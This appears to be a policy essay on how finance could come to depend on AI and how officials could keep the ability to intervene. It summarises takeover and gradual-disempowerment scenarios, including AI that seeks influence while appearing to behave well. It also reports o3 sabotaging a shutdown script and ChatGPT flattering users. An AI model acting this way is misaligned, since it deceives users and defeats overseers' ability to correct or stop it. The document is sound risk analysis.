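Officials usually have options between leaving a system fully on and switching it off. They can restrict what it does, return to an earlier version, or give some of its work to another system. These options can rescue the bank in the high-dependence example.

Suppose the bank lets its AI release payments only to people and firms the customer has paid before. This stops 90% of the fraud but holds back 100,000 urgent payments a day. The manual team can make 50,000 of them, so the bank misses the other 50,000.

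| Choice at high dependence | Expected harm from the fault | Cost of missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the system on | £60 million | £0 | £60 million |
| Switch it off | £0 | £90 million | £90 million |
| Allow only familiar payees | £6 million | £10 million | £16 million |

The restriction works so well because the bank knows where the fault causes harm. If the wrong payments were spread evenly, holding back a fifth of all payments would prevent only a fifth of the harm, and the total would be £58 million, barely better than leaving the system on. A limit is therefore most useful against a fault that people at least partly understand, or one that does most of its damage through a few large transactions.

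Engineers can roll back a faulty AI system without understanding the fault, but the earlier version has to be sound. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI moved gradually to avoid causing new problems, and users had a working service throughout.

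Rollbacks can also go wrong. In June 2012, technicians at the Royal Bank of Scotland group upgraded the software that updated customers' accounts overnight. When they noticed problems, they removed the upgrade without testing the removal first, and the older version turned out to be incompatible. More than 6.5 million customers could not reliably see their balances or make payments, some of them for weeks. UK regulators fined the group's banks £56 million in 2014. A bank should therefore test the return to an old version as thoroughly as the move to a new one. Even a well-tested rollback can't help if a new kind of crisis exposes a weakness that the model has had since its first version.

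Replacing part of a system works best when the urgent tasks are simple and separate from the rest. Breeden asks whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions after a cyberattack, and points to Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, as a precedent. For example, a second bank could pay wages from a recent list of employees while the first bank's AI was off. It would need that list, permission to use it, enough spare capacity and a different AI model. With the same model, it might repeat the errors that made the first bank switch its system off.

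## Scenarios of complete reliance on AI

Limiting, rolling back or replacing an AI system works only if somebody can judge its output or another system can do its work. Under complete reliance, people can no longer perform a function without AI, so the only replacement for one AI system is another.

The scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) raised the possibility of complete reliance on AI in finance in December 2025. Writers on AI safety had already described similar outcomes for whole economies. None of these scenarios has happened, so the best available way to test them is to check whether each step follows from the one before.

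### The ESRB advisers' list

Cecchetti and colleagues start from five sources of systemic risk that long predate AI. Liquidity mismatches arise because banks and funds promise quick access to money they have put into assets that are slow to sell. They become dangerous when investors suddenly doubt an asset they had treated as safe. Common exposures leave many firms vulnerable to the same shock, such as a wave of mortgage defaults. Interconnectedness spreads one firm's losses to the firms that deal with it. When a critical service, such as a payment network, lacks substitutes, its failure harms everyone who uses it. Leverage, or borrowing, amplifies booms and busts.

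The table lists eleven existing features of AI that could make these problems worse, starting with the one they consider most important.

| Feature of AI | How it could cause trouble |
|---|---|
| Hard to monitor | Users and supervisors can't tell whether a system is doing what they intended |
| Few providers | Many firms depend on one company, and newcomers can't afford to compete |
| Similar models | Firms react to news in the same way |
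| Too much trust | People extend AI from tasks it does well to tasks nobody has tested |
| Speed | Losses spread before anyone can stop them |
| Opacity | Employees or firms use AI to hide what they are doing |
| Malicious use | Criminals or hostile states attack banks and payment systems |
| False output | Investors act on the same invented fact, then all sell when they discover the error |
| Reliance on past data | Models underestimate events that have rarely or never happened |
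| Unsettled law | A court ruling makes a widely used tool unavailable |
| Complexity | Nobody can explain a surprising result, so users rush to abandon investments based on it |

Cecchetti and colleagues think that poor monitoring worsens all five sources of risk, while unsettled law worsens only the lack of substitutes. They caution that the number of sources each problem worsens doesn't measure its severity.

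They then add two possible future developments. The first is AI self-awareness that leads to a loss of human control. An AI system might ignore commands, pretend to follow them or change the goals people gave it. This probably does not require self-awareness, since OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in a few test runs, and its behaviour can be explained without assuming that it was conscious. The second is reliance on AI so complete that we are "no longer capable of doing tasks ourselves".

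### Harm without misbehaving AI

Cecchetti and colleagues link complete reliance on AI to every source of systemic risk except leverage. Firms that could not do the work themselves would have to accept the preferences providers had built into the AI. Those preferences would determine how much risk the financial system took, and therefore the size of its liquidity mismatches and common exposures. They would also affect how closely firms were connected and how easily a firm could replace its provider.

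Suppose ten banks each have £100 billion in deposits, and all let one provider's AI system decide how much to keep in cash. Keeping 10% instead of 20% lets each bank lend another £10 billion. If that earns an extra 2%, the ten banks together gain £2 billion a year. A provider that receives a share of its clients' profits will prefer 10%. But suppose the lower cash level also causes one extra crisis every 20 years, which costs the economy £60 billion. That averages £3 billion a year, so the public would be better off with 20%. The system causes this harm even though it follows its instructions without error, because it serves the interests of the provider and the banks rather than those of the public.

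Today a bank could set its AI system to keep more cash, and regulators require banks to hold a minimum of easily sold assets. With complete reliance on AI, banks and regulators would still have the legal power to set these levels, but they would need AI to work out whether a given level, such as 20%, was enough.

Cecchetti and colleagues don't explain why they leave out leverage. A system that decides how much risk firms take would presumably also influence how much they borrow, so one could link complete reliance to all five sources.

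Their discussion of complete reliance is speculative and only a few sentences long. It cites research on deskilling but gives no example of a financial function that has reached this point and no estimate of how likely complete reliance is. They consider only the eleven existing features when discussing the market failures that might justify regulation. In a shorter policy note, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues discuss complete reliance in a single sentence.

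They also set aside more disruptive scenarios for the wider economy as "highly uncertain", although they point out that finance depends on it. If an AI system that ran the power grid or telephone network failed, the failure could paralyse digital payments and trading and quickly cause a financial crisis.

### An early version in fiction

In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, and the Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. When the music starts to sound wrong, they complain to the committee that runs the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the rest of the Machine. They get used to each new defect. Then the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs repair, and nobody understands the whole Machine well enough to save it.

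People die because they have lost both the skill to repair the Machine and any other way to live, not because it intends to harm them. Modern writers have tried to explain how a real economy might reach a similar point.

### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, described two ways people could lose control, one slow and one sudden.

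The slow failure begins because some goals are easier to measure than others. A bank can easily measure this quarter's profit, but not whether its loans will improve its customers' lives. It can therefore raise profit by trial and error, testing thousands of strategies and keeping those that work. AI makes this method far more powerful, so Christiano expects measurable goals to displace what people really want. Companies would at first profit by serving customers, but eventually by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Investors would own shares in these companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had influence.

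For a while, people would correct such problems by choosing better measures or restricting what AI could do. Eventually the economy would become too complex for them to do this without AI, and the AI they used would also pursue something measurable. Countries that slowed down would fall behind. Since people might still be getting richer, most of them might never agree that something had gone wrong.

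The sudden failure could happen only if some AI systems sought influence. Developers keep the systems that perform well, and people give those systems more responsibility. A system that seeks influence therefore has a reason to perform well, and developers could struggle to tell it from one that just does its job. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. If they became common, they would behave well while people could still recover from their failure, and might stop once recovery was no longer possible.

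Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, creating conditions that other systems had not encountered in training, and those would fail too. This would resemble a financial crisis in which no one could step in. In 2022 the Bank of England could buy gilts because its own staff and systems were still working, whereas in Christiano's scenario the authorities depend on the same kind of AI as everyone else.

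In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to take back most work after handing it to something like 100 billion AI workers. They would have no other way to get it done, and the AI would be powerful enough to stop them from trying.

### Companies that mostly trade with each other

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells a story driven by competition between companies. Companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies trade with each other because they can agree deals faster. Eventually they can buy everything they need from each other, and form what Critch calls a production web.

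These companies try to maximise production. They sell people cheap goods, so courts find it hard to identify any harm. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

In one of Critch's several versions of the production web story, banks run by people are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies and leave the authorities without a paper trail. In another, banks automate to keep the companies' business. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, and most others then loosen their rules too. Some people ask their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments find that they could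 do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch varies the details to show that the ending doesn't depend on who does what. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, if one bank refused to automate, the companies would use another. An intervention against a single firm or AI system would therefore change little, and reducing the competitive pressure on all of them might work better.

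*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes how people would lose their bargaining power if an economy completely reliant on AI could sustain itself without them, because it would have no need to trade with them.

Competition explains why companies would automate, but not why their owners would lose control. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as fast and efficient, trade with the same partners, and still spend its profits as the shareholders wished. The scenario therefore also has to assume that the companies' real goals differ from their owners'. Critch supposes that training has shaped these goals in ways nobody can read, so even the directors can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

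### People who stop learning

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a scenario that leads to complete reliance in fewer steps. Companies replace workers with AI, and governments may support everyone who loses a job. But people then have little reason to gain knowledge that AI can already provide. In the resulting state, called enfeeblement, people depend on AI for basic needs and no longer have effective control, though nobody has taken it by force.

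*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that when organisations delegate decisions such as lending to AI, individuals lose the people who used to exercise judgement on their behalf, like a loan officer who might have argued for an exception. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that firms will need more and more AI just to keep up with automated rivals, until nobody can remove it from markets without risking a collapse.

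The weakest premise is that people learn only what they need for work. Computers have played chess better than any human for many years, and millions of people still study the game. But crisis management requires skill in specific, less enjoyable tasks, such as running bond auctions, which few people are likely to practise unless their work requires it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

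*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Another reason is that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the US, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%.

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
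2. People influence them through deliberate acts such as voting, and also because these institutions need human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI can pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others, for example when companies use their wealth to influence governments.
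6. If all of them drift in the same direction, people lose the power to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to survive.

People could lose influence over the economy even if no AI disobeys anyone, and they might remain comfortable for a long time. Suppose wages rise from £600 billion in an economy of £1 trillion to £900 billion in an economy of £10 trillion. Workers are 50% richer, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 9%, so companies have much less reason to produce what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

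Late in the scenario, financial markets move too fast for people to take part and become too complex for them to regulate. Good employment figures in the early years would not refute the scenario, because wages might rise at first and collapse only when automation was nearly complete.

If wages fall as a share of income, more of the income goes to the owners of companies, who are also people. The result could be extreme inequality, with a few people holding most of the power. Humanity as a whole would lose power only if the owners also handed their decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push owners to do this, because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee it closely.

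### How the scenarios compare

The table treats Christiano's slow and sudden failures separately, because only the sudden one needs AI that seeks influence.

| Scenario | What people lose | Must AI have bad aims? | What prevents reversal | Role of finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow failure | Influence over society's direction | No, but it pursues poor measures of what people want | The economy is too complex for people to correct | Investors own companies but don't control them |
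| Sudden failure | Command of companies, governments and armies | Yes, some systems seek influence | Systems fail together, and people can't remove the AI | AI-run companies might take investors' money |
| Production web | Bargaining power, then the means to live | Not hostile ones, but its goals conflict with people's | People depend on the companies for basic needs | Banks automate or lose business to digital currencies |
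| Enfeeblement | Skills and the motivation to learn | No | Nobody can do the work without AI | Lending and other services are among the tasks people hand over |
| Gradual disempowerment | Influence over the economy, government and culture | No | The institutions that might help face the same pressures | Markets become too fast and complex for people |

Even a slow decline can leave too little time to intervene. People must notice it, decide what to do and act before the damage becomes irreversible, and there may be no event that alerts them. Suppose the last people who can run a country's payments without AI will retire in 15 years, leaving nobody to teach their successors. If officials recognise the problem in year 10, take two years to pass a law and need ten years to train replacements, they will finish in year 22, seven years after the last experts retire.

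### The comparison with electricity and software

Modern societies already rely completely on systems that few people understand. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after 12:30 p.m. Spanish time. Many card payments failed, and people without cash struggled to buy food. Very few people know how to restart a national grid, but the operators had plans and staff for it. They started hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, brought in electricity from France and Morocco, and restored Spain's transmission network by about 4 a.m. the next day.

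A society can depend on a technology permanently and still recover from its failure, as long as enough specialists keep the necessary skills. The same could be true of AI, and many narrow uses of it are more like electricity than like these scenarios. For example, a system that blocks suspicious card payments does one job within limits that people set.

Relying on AI is less like relying on an electricity grid when people delegate judgement to it, partly because errors are harder to see. When a grid fails, the lights go out, and engineers can check its frequency against a fixed standard, which in Europe is 50 cycles a second. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans can see when borrowers default. But if the AI rejects 5,000 applicants who would have repaid, those mistakes don't appear in the bank's loan records. The bank could discover them only by lending to some people the AI would reject,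 or by finding out whether rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders.

Judgement involves choosing between aims. An electricity grid can prioritise a hospital over a factory only if people give it a rule for doing so. In a banking crisis, an AI system could forecast the effects of each option perfectly and still choose one that most voters would reject.

Ordinary software is a closer comparison, since firms use it to apply rules that people once applied themselves. In April 2020, as unemployment claims surged, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language about 60 years old that the state's systems still used. Few people knew it, but those who did could read the code line by line, which engineers can't yet do with a large AI model.

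Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines mostly took over narrow tasks, so workers could move to more complex ones. A calculator, for example, does arithmetic but leaves a person to decide what to calculate and what the answer means. If AI can also do the more complex tasks, workers may have no other work to move to.

### Whether reliable AI would preserve human control

If engineers could build AI that always told its users the truth and did what they asked, no system would seek influence for itself. This would prevent the sudden failure Christiano describes, and investors would no longer have manipulative advisers. It would also make Critch's scenario less plausible, because companies would keep following their owners' instructions.

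Such AI could help people intervene. An official could ask it what would happen if a certain bank closed, or use it as an honest tutor to practise for a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep pace with automated competitors.

Even reliable AI wouldn't prevent enfeeblement and might speed it up, because people have the least reason to practise work that AI always does well. Reliability also wouldn't answer the main argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, that the economy as a whole can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions. Suppose two banks each tell their AI to make the bank grow faster than its rival. Both systems obey, and both banks lend too much, which makes the financial system fragile even though neither bank intended it.

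Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish AI that pursues the wrong goals from AI that malfunctions. They argue that malfunctions might still occur if researchers learned how to give AI the right goals, because they are difficult to rule out in advance. A society that had given AI enough access and authority to cause a disaster would therefore remain vulnerable.

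People can direct work without being able to do it, as a taxi passenger who can't drive does. Officials who couldn't run a payment system could still order a reliable AI to pay wages first. They would have real control, but they would lose it if a cyberattack or legal dispute made the AI unavailable. They would also need to know enough to give sensible orders.

### Whether owners, voters and courts could change course

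Shareholders can elect new directors, who can replace a company's managers or its software. This power is of little use if shareholders can't tell whether the company is serving them or if every alternative works the same way. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that wealth doesn't guarantee influence, but it is weak evidence that humanity as a whole could lose power to machines, because the aristocrats lost power to other people.

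Voters could tax AI companies and share the money among everyone. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. They compare this situation to that of countries that live on oil revenue, where governments have less need to listen to taxpayers. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive such wealth, although Norway's government still needs its citizens' taxes and work.

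Courts and regulators can order a company to stop, and companies often obey, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023. In Critch's story, the law fails because competition cases depend on harm to consumers, and consumers are enjoying cheap goods. Parliaments could change that test, but they would find it harder to help judges who relied on AI to interpret laws too complex for any person to follow. Most people already need a lawyer to understand much of the law, but they can ask a second human lawyer to check the first one's advice.

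Authorities have unusually strong powers over finance because banks need licences and access to central bank money. The production web could escape some of these powers by using its own digital currencies. But as long as its companies owed taxes in official money and wanted to buy things from people who used it, they would need some access to the regulated system, and governments could set conditions on that access.

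Officials might have these powers but find them too harmful to use. Cutting automated companies off from the banking system would also cut off their customers and suppliers. The more people depended on AI, the more certain officials would have to be before acting, as with switching off a single system.

### Criticisms and replies

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes problems worse but not feedback that would slow or reverse them. He mainly criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both show society moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although history is full of conflict over new technology. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor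 that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it.

Jedlička also thinks people's expectations could change the outcome. Just as fear that a bank will fail can make it fail, fear of losing influence to AI may lead people to organise long before they lose any. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

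*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) had already answered part of this criticism, arguing that people might fail to notice the problem or to work together to stop it. Companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence voters and governments, and countries that hold back may lose ground to those that don't. Christiano and Critch also include resistance in their scenarios, such as popular movements for reform and calls for a shutdown, but they expect it to fail.

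Jedlička's criticism is therefore most persuasive against the idea of a steady decline. He gives good reasons to expect resistance but doesn't show that it would succeed. Resistance could even cause a crisis, for example if frightened customers rushed to withdraw their money from banks that relied on AI.

Finance offers plenty of examples of corrective feedback. Regulators limited price movements in individual shares after the flash crash, and firms now restrict AI agents partly because they don't know who would be liable for mistakes. But the regulators were responding to a visible failure, and the firms fear a loss of their own. A gradual decline in skill may produce neither a visible failure nor a fear of loss until somebody needs the skill.

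In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take the risk seriously but insist that each step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence. They argue that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A complete argument has to explain how all of these would disappear.

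A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each of the six steps in *Gradual Disempowerment* has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all six are true is

0.8^6 ≈ 26%

The first two steps mostly describe the world today. If they are certain, the figure rises to 0.8^4, or about 41%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a conclusion can be much less certain than any step leading to it, and that moderate doubt about each step is not enough to dismiss the risk.

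Published estimates rest mainly on personal judgement. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 post in which Critch put the chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result at 50%, on top of other risks from AI. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their review of loss-of-control scenarios because of "its uncertain nature".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published in February, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. AI has become considerably more capable in the ten months since the report's publication, so its assessment of AI's abilities may already be out of date.

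Bengio and his colleagues treated people's growing reliance on AI as a separate risk. They found early evidence that it can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. This is evidence for one of the first steps towards complete reliance, but it covers individuals over fairly short periods. It doesn't show that a whole profession has lost the ability to work without AI, or that people could not relearn the work.

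## Ways to keep people able to intervene

Few financial firms have handed a whole function to AI, so most can still keep the people and systems they would need to take a function back from it. Researchers, regulators and central banks have proposed measures to protect each of the five conditions for an intervention: time, information, skill, working tools and substitutes. None of these measures has been tested in a crisis involving AI, so the evidence for them comes mainly from earlier crises and other industries.

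### Lending that starts automatically

Central banks normally decide case by case whether to open an emergency lending programme. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make crises move too fast for this. They propose lending that starts without human action when market indicators cross a set threshold. Banks could borrow, and perhaps other firms with a large role in important markets. Borrowers would agree in advance what collateral to pledge and what "haircut" applies, which is the gap between the collateral's value and the loan. With a 10% haircut, a bond worth £100 secures a loan of £90.

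As in the two-bank example, the promise has to come before the banks' AI systems decide whether to run. In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson suggests releasing the money while the systems are still deciding.

Automatic central bank lending already exists on a small scale. If a euro-area bank ends the day owing money on its central bank account, the central bank automatically treats the shortfall as a request for an overnight loan against collateral. This works because the shortfall is easy to measure and the loan lasts one night, whereas a market-wide crisis is much harder to define.

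If a lending facility had been set to open when the 30-year gilt yield rose by 45 basis points in a day, it would have opened on Monday 26 September 2022, well over a day before the Bank of England acted. But officials rejected loans as a remedy once they understood the problem facing liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. On another day, the same rise in yields might have been a false alarm.

An automatic response saves time because people decide in advance when to use it, but that is also when they know least about the crisis. The cost of a mistake depends on which tool the central bank uses. Suppose a trigger fires by mistake and bond prices then fall by 10%. If the central bank has lent £10 billion against £12 billion of bonds, the bonds are still worth £10.8 billion and cover the loan. If it has bought £10 billion of bonds, it has lost £1 billion. Secured lending is therefore easier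 to automate safely than buying assets, although a fixed trigger still can't distinguish an insolvent bank from one that is only short of cash.

Automatic lending could also be limited to an amount that gives officials time to make this judgement. For example, a bank with £6 billion in cash would run out in three hours if its customers were withdrawing £2 billion an hour. An automatic loan of up to £10 billion would give officials up to five more hours to examine the bank's finances, after which a person would have to approve any further lending. The bank could gain the same five hours by holding £10 billion more in cash, but if it could earn 2 percentage points more by lending that money out, this would cost it £200 million a year. The automatic loan costs little until the bank needs it, though the promise of one may encourage banks to hold less cash.

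Since January 2025, pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds have been able to sign up for a Bank of England facility that lends cash against gilts when the gilt market is in severe trouble. They complete the legal and technical work beforehand, which would avoid much of the overnight design work of 2022, but officials still decide when to open the facility. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that central banks check whether their facilities can reach more kinds of firms much faster, and perhaps use AI to help manage them.

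Danielsson and Uthemann also describe a more ambitious version, in which the central bank's own AI tests possible interventions and carries out the best one, alone or under human supervision. This AI could adapt to an unexpected crisis better than a fixed trigger could. But the proposal is hard to reconcile with their own warning that AI is least reliable in severe crises. People can at least read the rules for a fixed trigger and debate them beforehand.

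### Links between official and private AI

To choose an intervention quickly, an authority needs to know how banks' AI systems will react to it. Danielsson and Uthemann propose direct links that would let the authority's AI query those systems in repeated rounds.

A financial authority might ask ten banks' AI systems what they would sell if gilt prices fell by 5%. If each would sell £1 billion, the authority might estimate that the combined sales would push prices down by another 3%, and ask again about a fall of 8%. If the additional sales shrink with each round, the market would probably settle, but if they grow, the authority has early warning of a possible crisis. It could then repeat the exercise with an offer of emergency lending to see how much selling the offer prevents.

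People have already done something similar, but more slowly. In the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario, which ran from June 2023 to November 2024, about 50 firms described how they would respond to a market shock, and some revised their plans after learning how others would act. Danielsson sees the exercise as an early step towards AI links, which he considers technically straightforward.

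Even if the systems answered accurately, they might also react to the questions. If a central bank suddenly asked every bank about a fall in gilt prices, the systems might infer that one was coming and sell gilts. Asking about many markets every day would make any single question less revealing. The links would also need strong security, because an attacker who gained control of them might reach many banks at once.

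### Practising without AI

EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* recommends regular "AI-off" drills for critical work, registers of what depends on AI, and checks that staff have kept their skills. It points out that changing suppliers doesn't bring back a lost skill, and that staff at many firms may lose the same skill together because they use the same tools. EthicAI is a British company that sells assessments of how organisations manage AI, so it has a commercial interest in more checks, but it says firms could carry out its recommendations themselves.

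A bank could start with a drill that poses no risk to customers. Once a month, its treasury staff could forecast the day's cash by hand before looking at the AI's forecast, then investigate the differences. If 20 people each spent 12 days a year on this, at £500 a day, it would cost £120,000 a year. In a harder drill, the bank would switch off the AI for a small share of real payments on a busy day, without warning, and measure how many urgent payments staff completed in time. This would reveal more about how much the bank depends on the AI but could delay some payments.

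Other fields try to preserve old skills. In January 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because satellite navigation might fail or be attacked. But practice doesn't guarantee good performance, as the Boeing 747 study showed. In Park and colleagues' model, people keep more skill when AI is sometimes unavailable, but this supports regular practice only if the model's assumptions are right.

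Central banks can test their tools and their staff together. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York periodically makes small trades to check that it is ready for operations it may need later. If the Bank of England had tried this with index-linked gilts before 2022, it would have discovered that it had no way to buy them, and it would have had time to build one.

Larger exercises test whether firms and authorities can work together. In the UK, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, made up of firms and authorities, maintains a library of scenarios. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), draft guidance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, describes a scenario added this year. In it, criminals use AI agents to get past a firm's controls, create staff accounts, and commit theft and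 fraud. This scenario tests defences against AI, whereas an exercise about dependence would start with several banks' own cash-management systems becoming unreliable on the same morning. Participants would have to respond without AI.

Firms can also keep a small expert team that handles a fraction of the real work by hand every day. Sharing a team among banks would be cheaper but riskier. Suppose each of ten banks needs 25 people to send 1,000 urgent payments a day, and they share a team of 50. The team could fully cover two banks. If all ten lost their AI at once, each would get five people, who could send only 200 of its 1,000 urgent payments.

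### Other ways to pay

When there is too much work for people to do by hand, the economy needs another system. After Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid in autumn 2022, the country's central bank and commercial banks set up the Power Banking network. They equipped selected branches with generators and backup communications so that people could get cash and other basic services during long blackouts, even at banks where they had no account. Competing banks can therefore organise a shared emergency service within months. But this network was set up for power cuts, and corrupted account records would be a different problem.

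Breeden cites the network as a precedent for one institution taking over another's basic functions. She compares the idea to deposit insurance, but for cyberattacks instead of financial failures. She also asks whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from empty machines.

The replacement bank would need recent account records. Many US banks store a protected copy of customers' account data every night in a standard format, as part of a scheme called Sheltered Harbor. The replacement bank could use this copy to let each customer withdraw a limited amount, based on the previous night's balance.

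Sweden has worked on a simpler fallback. Swedes rarely use cash, so a long card payment failure could leave many unable to buy food. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, has been working with banks, card companies and shops to let people buy essentials such as food, medicine and fuel by card even if communications fail for up to seven days. It set a target date of 1 July 2026.

Normally, a shop's card terminal contacts the customer's bank, which checks the balance and looks for fraud, often with AI. In an offline payment, the customer inserts the card and enters a PIN, the card's chip checks the PIN, and the terminal checks that the amount is within a limit. The terminal then stores the payment and sends it to the bank when the connection returns. Until then, the bank can't check whether the customer has enough money.

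If 200,000 people in a city each spent £20 a day this way for seven days, shops would accept £28 million of payments without checking customers' balances. If banks later could not collect 2% of that, the loss would be £560,000. Shops and banks need to agree beforehand who bears that loss. A limit of, say, £150 per card would restrict what a thief could spend. Shops would also have to wait for their money. A supermarket with offline sales of £40,000 a day would be owed £280,000 by the end of the week, while its suppliers expected payment.

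Offline payments could also help if an AI fraud check went wrong, provided that banks could deliberately switch terminals to offline mode. A simple spending limit would temporarily replace the AI check, and nobody would need to review payments by hand. But this fallback covers only purchases in shops, so firms would need another way to pay wages and large bills.

Cash works without a payment terminal, but only if people have some and shops accept it. As fewer customers use cash, each bank and shop can save money by no longer handling it, but the country then loses a fallback. Since 2021, Swedish law has required the largest banks to provide places to withdraw cash, a rare case of a government making firms keep a fallback they might otherwise have dropped.

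### Finding out where AI makes decisions

Authorities can plan these fallbacks better if they know which functions depend on AI. Danielsson wants them to record how each division of a firm uses AI, including the type of system, who supplied it and how it was trained. The division matters because AI in a bank's treasury could speed up a run, while AI in its marketing department is unlikely to cause one. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, some banks' treasuries already use AI extensively.

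Such a register would still record firms' use of AI but not their dependence on it, unless supervisors also asked how much of the work staff had recently done without AI. Cecchetti and colleagues add that firms using AI should have to show that they can understand the risks, much as bank managers must show that they are fit for their jobs. They also want supervisors to have enough staff and computing resources of their own.

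Stress tests could show what happens when AI fails at several firms at once. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests and accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejected this description in her April reply, citing a 2022 discussion paper, 2023 principles for managing models, regular surveys and meetings with firms, and a group of experts from the public and private sectors. She agreed that stress tests were useful and said the Bank was analysing AI scenarios and adding them to cyber and operational tests. She did not commit to a separate AI test. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) has since given examples of good and poor practice.

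The Bank had acted, but most of the work in Breeden's letter is research, monitoring and guidance, and the letter mentions no requirement for firms to show that they could work without AI. Monitoring may be enough when regulators can reduce a risk quickly after it appears. It is less suited to the loss of skilled staff, because training replacements can take years.

### What the rules on human oversight cover

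Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The Act also requires firms that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its oversight duty was due to apply only from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. In finance, the high-risk category mainly covers decisions about individuals' credit, life insurance and health insurance. It does not generally include trading, payments between banks or liquidity management, where a failure could spread fastest.

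The FSB's guidance covers all kinds of financial firms but isn't binding. Its June 2026 draft contains 12 practices. Practice 10 calls for overseers with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests that firms investigate staff who approve everything an agent recommends and require human approval for large transactions. The table compares Article 14 with the three practices most relevant to intervention.

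| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | What a firm could still fail to test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand, override and stop the system | Whether they could make the decisions themselves |
| FSB practice 10 | Meaningful oversight, with checks on how well overseers perform | Whether overseers could do the work with the AI off |
| FSB practice 11 | Tests and exercises that include AI-related cyber and technology risks | Whether staff could cope if the scenario removed the AI |
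| FSB practice 12 | Exit plans for important uses, which may include working by hand | Whether enough skilled staff remain to carry out the plan |

None of the four specifically requires a firm to test whether its staff could run a function unaided. EthicAI criticizes practices 10 and 12 for this omission and proposes its drills as the remedy.

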